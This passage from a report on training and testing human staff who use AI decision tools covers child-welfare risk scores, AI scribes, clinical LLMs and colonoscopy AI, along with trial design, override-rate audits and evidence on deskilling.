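A page full of warnings can protect an employer by shifting blame to the worker. If a child comes to harm after the tool gives a low risk score, the agency can point to the warning against relying on the score. "Exercise professional judgement at all times" is especially useful to the agency, which can cite it after any mistake, but it doesn't help workers avoid mistakes.

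Writers can check each instruction against what a worker can do with the information and time she has. She can check whether a file belongs to the right family, but not whether an AI scribe's summaries show a slight gender bias across hundreds of notes, so the employer should be the one to check for bias. The page should also include the employer's own duties, as Eastmere's does by reporting its test results, naming a contact and promising a reply.

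Records of when staff disagree with an AI tool can be used to defend staff or to blame them. Nonalgorithmic describes a US pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, will approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI hadn't. Someone who saw only one of these decisions might have blamed the reviewer for departing from the AI's result, but together the decisions raise doubts about the AI.

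In Allegheny, however, managers reviewed overrides every month, and workers felt watched. Eastmere's promise not to use the notes to rate staff addresses this only if managers keep it. A court or an inquiry could still ask for the notes after a child has died, so the agency should get legal advice before making the promise and tell staff plainly what it doesn't cover.

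## How should a training programme be built and tested?

Staff can understand a page of guidance and still follow a wrong score, so training has to include practice in making decisions as well as explanations. It also helps to design the test before the lessons, an approach called backward design that Kawakami and colleagues borrow from education research. Trainers first decide what people should be able to do after the training, then how to measure it, and then what to teach. Workers can help develop the measures by describing what they would do differently if the training had worked.

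### A protocol for one tool

The steps below would suit a hospital or agency that is introducing one tool. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. Define the decision the tool supports and the errors it is likely to cause. In Eastmere, the fictional county with a 1–5 referral score, a duplicate file can make a score too low, and a worker may take a blank score to mean low risk.
2. Measure how well staff decide without the tool. Before launch, the agency can also run the tool silently, storing its output without showing it to anyone, to learn how often it is wrong locally.
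3. Teach what the output means and what it leaves out, using the tool's own interpretation guidance.
4. Let staff practise on local cases, some with seeded errors, and tell them after each case whether they were right to follow the tool. Include every known kind of failure, because people mostly learn to watch for the kinds they have met. Include correct outputs that staff will be tempted to reject, too.
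5. Test staff on new cases without feedback.
6. Supervise early use. A supervisor goes through some of each worker's real decisions, including ones where the worker agreed with the tool.
7. Retrain staff when the tool changes, so that they don't go on believing things about it that are no longer true, as happened in Allegheny.

Practice and test cases need right answers, which many referrals don't have. An agency can use referrals where the law determines the decision, or where several senior workers independently reached the same decision without seeing a score. A risk score doesn't recommend anything, so "wrong advice" here means a score that points away from the agreed decision. A seeded error could be a score from another family's file, or a low score on a referral that legally requires a visit. Referrals without an agreed answer are good for discussion, but trainers shouldn't mark them.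 Trainers should seed errors only in copies of old cases, never in live records.

### A sample half-day course

Eastmere could fit the teaching, practice and test into one morning:

| When | What staff do | Evidence for this part |
|---|---|---|
| A week before, 45 minutes | Decide 12 referrals without the score | Provides the baseline; not a teaching method |
| 9:00–9:30 | Read the one-page guidance and answer questions about it | Field studies found that workers misread scores, but no trial has tested this remedy |
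| 9:30–9:50 | Guess the score for five families, then see it | Researchers have proposed it for screeners but not tested it |
| 9:50–11:00 | Decide ten referrals with the score, three of them with seeded errors, and get feedback after each | Experiments with students and online volunteers |
| 11:15–11:45 | Discuss two referrals that have no agreed answer, and what the score leaves out of each | Mostly judgement |
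| 11:45–12:30 | Decide 12 new referrals, six with right and six with wrong advice, without feedback | Measures both kinds of error |
| First month | Go through ten real decisions with a supervisor | Judgement |
| Three months later, 60 minutes | Decide 12 new referrals with the score and six without it | Shows whether the effect lasts, which nobody knows |
| Each new version of the tool | Spend 30 minutes on what has changed, then decide six new cases | Judgement |

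An error rate of three in ten is probably far higher than staff will meet at work. Trainers should tell staff this, who may otherwise come to expect the tool to fail and start rejecting good outputs. For an AI scribe, staff would check drafts against recordings using the routine described earlier, and the seeded errors would include omissions.

### What published courses teach and measure

*Beyond the Black Box* describes a much shorter course, a 30-minute workshop for doctors in their first three years of internal medicine training. It replaced a journal club session and ran six times between July and December 2025. The doctors prompted an LLM about a fictional patient, compared the answers in small groups and learned a structured way to appraise them. They filled in anonymous surveys immediately before and after. The share who felt confident about appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to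 79.5%, and 90.5% rated the session 4 or 5 out of 5.

The rise in confidence may be much smaller than it looks. Of 72 eligible doctors, 53 answered the survey before the workshop and 44 answered the one after it, so the two percentages represent 32 and 35 confident doctors. If the second group was the first minus nine doctors who were still unconfident, confidence among the original 53 rose only from 60% to 66%. Concern about inaccurate AI predictions also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%, which could reflect better judgement or just more suspicion.

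The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2026) is far broader and divides training into three phases. Before adopting AI, endoscopists should be competent without it and should learn how such systems work, how to read their performance figures and where they fail. During training, they learn about automation bias and the opposite tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make a mistake. Once they work independently, their service monitors their performance. The curriculum sets no hours or pass mark and has no results yet. It rests on a vote by experts, 99% of whom agreed that there should be programmes with practical training on approved systems. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested how to train endoscopists to interact with AI.

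*Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 programmes with about 2,160 learners, found through a search in August 2024. Two thirds of the programmes introduced learners to AI, and a third covered critical appraisal. Almost half lasted less than a week.

| What the evaluation measured | Programmes |
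|---|---|
| Learners' reactions, such as satisfaction | 19 |
| Attitudes, including confidence | 21 |
| Knowledge or skills, by a test | 6 |
| Behaviour at work | 2 |
| Changes in the organisation or benefits to patients | 0 |

The two programmes in the behaviour row reported outcomes such as learners joining AI research or starting PhDs, which don't show whether anyone became better at catching an AI's mistakes.

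Satisfaction scores measure how participants felt about a session. Knowledge scores are more useful, but a doctor can know that LLMs hallucinate and still accept a wrong diagnosis, as the AI-trained doctors in the Lahore trial did. Self-ratings are weaker evidence than knowledge scores. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* evaluated a workshop that taught students to verify AI output. The students rated their own competence and the instructors were also the assessors, which the researchers acknowledge may have encouraged favourable answers.

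Before-and-after scores can also change without any training. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some participants played the part of an LLM in training. Their trust in AI fell by 0.43, from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's trust also fell, by 0.37. Without a control group, the researchers might have attributed the whole 0.43 drop to the exercise.

### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

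A practical test resembles the job more closely. *Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency* proposes testing specialist trainees at practical exam stations with AI scenarios and having them document their own reasoning when they use AI output.

Such a test should report over-reliance, under-reliance and final accuracy. It should also split accuracy by whether the advice was right, because a single average can hide poor decisions made when the advice is wrong. In the autism study, Leroy and colleagues found that participants using the program made the right decision 57% of the time overall, 62.5% when the program was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

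An agency can use these results to judge a course, but not to certify an individual worker. Someone who gets four of six cases right despite wrong advice could have a true success rate anywhere from 22% to 96%. An agency could reasonably offer more practice to a worker who followed all six wrong scores, but not discipline her for it.

### The trial that would isolate the effect of training

To find out whether training works, researchers would have to randomly assign staff to be trained or not, and give everyone a mixture of right and wrong AI advice. An agency can create an untrained group, which the Lahore trial lacked, by training half its staff now and half later. One programme that Woods and colleagues reviewed similarly compared 33 participants with 29 people on a waiting list.

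Suppose researchers test two courses on yes-or-no cases:

| | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Correct overall if the AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90% | 50% | 82.0% |
| Course A | 89% | 65% | 84.2% |
| Course B | 78% | 65% | 75.4% |

Courses A and B both raise accuracy by 15 points when the advice is wrong. When the advice is right, course A lowers accuracy by 1 point and course B lowers it by 12. The interaction is a course's effect when the advice is wrong minus its effect when the advice is right, which is 15 − (−1) = 16 points for A and 15 − (−12) = 27 points for B.

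The worse course has the larger interaction because it made people reject more advice, both right and wrong. A course that raised accuracy by 5 points with both kinds of advice would have no interaction, yet it would beat A and B with 87% correct overall. The interaction is worth testing because it shows whether training acts differently on right and wrong advice, but a large one doesn't prove that a course is good. Researchers also need to report the effects for right and wrong advice separately.

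Some participants should see each case with correct AI advice and others should see it with incorrect advice, so that the harder cases aren't all paired with the same kind of advice. The trial also needs some cases without AI advice. *AI Knows Best?*, the experiment on tutoring decisions, had a control group that saw no AI suggestions. The control group made the AI's mistakes less often than the people who saw its wrong suggestions, which is good evidence that the suggestions caused some of the errors.

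The analysis has to allow for clustering, because one person's decisions resemble each other. A cautious worker may reject all six wrong scores, and that isn't the same as six independent people rejecting one each. The usual correction divides the number of decisions by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's decisions. If 40 people each decide six cases with wrong advice and *ρ* is 0.2, the 240 decisions carry as much information about the effect of training as 120 independent ones. Doubling the cases per person raises this to 150, while doubling the number of people raises it to 240. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues made allowance for clustering, with an extra correction for having only 20 residents.

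On the same assumptions, a trial would need about 112 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% when the advice is wrong. Most agencies would have to join with others to recruit that many. Where teams decide together or colleagues swap tips, researchers should randomise whole teams, which requires even more people.

Everyone should take the test again some months later, with new cases, because a good result on the day of the course may only show that people remember what they were taught that morning.

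### How repeated use changes a tool's effect

By the time of a later test, staff have also been using the tool, and this can change how they respond to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They propose separating three effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures:

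| Staff, all tested in month six | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the tool | 70% |
| Are using it for the first time | 78% |
| Have used it since month one | 73% |
| Used it since month one and have just lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 8 points. The habituation effect is the change from repeated use, here a loss of 5 points, which leaves a total benefit of 3. The skilling effect is the difference in unaided skill between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it, here a loss of 4 points.

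If a tool does harm at first but helps once staff are used to it, they should get realistic practice before using it on real cases. If the benefit fades, as in the table, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular refresher training, or showing advice only where it is likely to help. They also recommend interviews, because the figures don't show whether staff have begun to follow all of the tool's advice or to ignore all of it.

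One proposed trial would measure all three effects by comparing people who always have the tool, people who never do, and people who either gain or lose it at staggered times. In one simulation of growing automation bias, this design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the tool's overall effect more accurately than randomising each case did, and thousands when the bias grew slowly.

Randomising each case, or each household as in the Colorado trial, is simpler, but every worker then uses the tool only some of the time. If workers follow a mostly accurate tool more as they get used to it, such a trial will understate the tool's eventual benefit. The method also assumes that the tool does not change, but LLMs often do.

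### What override rates can and can't reveal

In everyday practice, nobody knows straight away which outputs are right. Staff overrides of the tool are the easiest thing to count, but their frequency is a poor measure of how well staff use it.

In the used-car pricing experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode 30.5% of the AI's advice. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two thirds of the overrides were mistakes. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, participants rejected about 28% of its correct advice and followed about 61% of its wrong advice. Their override rate would have been the same if they had rejected all the wrong advice and only 7% of the correct advice.

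An override rate near zero is equally ambiguous. Sánchez points out that it may mean staff accept everything, the tool is accurate, the cases are easy or the workflow gives staff no chance to disagree. He suggests studying override rates alongside clinical audits and not judging performance by the rates alone. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, since it may follow a software update, a data fault or a change in the clients coming in.

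An audit should include cases where staff agreed with the tool, because automation bias can lead them to accept wrong outputs. If staff override 5% of outputs, 100 randomly chosen records will contain only about five overrides, so it's better to sample overrides and agreements separately, perhaps 30 of each. The sample should also include cases the tool didn't flag, or the audit will miss omission errors. Reviewers should read each file and reach their own view before they see the tool's output or the worker's decision, because the output may mislead them too.

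When no later event can show whether the worker was right, reviewers can judge whether the worker used the score critically. Two people should review each case independently, and the agency should report how often they agree. Agencies also need an outside measure of harm, such as hospital records, and several would probably have to pool their data to have enough cases.

Sánchez argues that human oversight is more likely to be meaningful if someone measures it, because a person can meet an oversight requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. He reports that a delay to the EU AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses became law in July 2026, so European employers have until December 2027 to prepare.

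### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

The best-known evidence that using AI might weaken clinicians' own skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors judge their work partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres performed without AI. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

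The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The study wasn't randomised, so other explanations remain possible, such as a change in the patients or the season. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

A newer study found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

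| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. After its removal, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from where it had started.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they performed the unaided procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear after endoscopists stop using AI. They also did not measure detection of small polyps, so they could have missed a loss that affected only those. Their confidence interval for experienced endoscopists is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

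AI might help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. But there were only six of them, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

None of this research involved social workers, and detecting polyps is very different from assessing a family. The case for practising without AI is still strong, because workers need their own assessment to check a score against. Mori and colleagues recommend monitoring performance before, during and after the introduction of AI, and suggest that a period without it may be needed to see its effect on unaided ability. Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided work, but notes that nobody knows how often to hold them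 or how small a decline they could detect.

In a small service, routine outcomes are not sensitive enough to show whether unaided skill has fallen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it. Test cases with agreed answers are more practical, which is why Eastmere's three-month test includes six referrals without the score. Between tests, screening teams could decide an occasional referral before opening the score, and social workers could write an occasional note without the scribe. Newly qualified workers should probably learn to assess referrals from the records before they see any scores. This is a judgement, but the Allegheny screeners who coped with wrong scores had learned the job that way.
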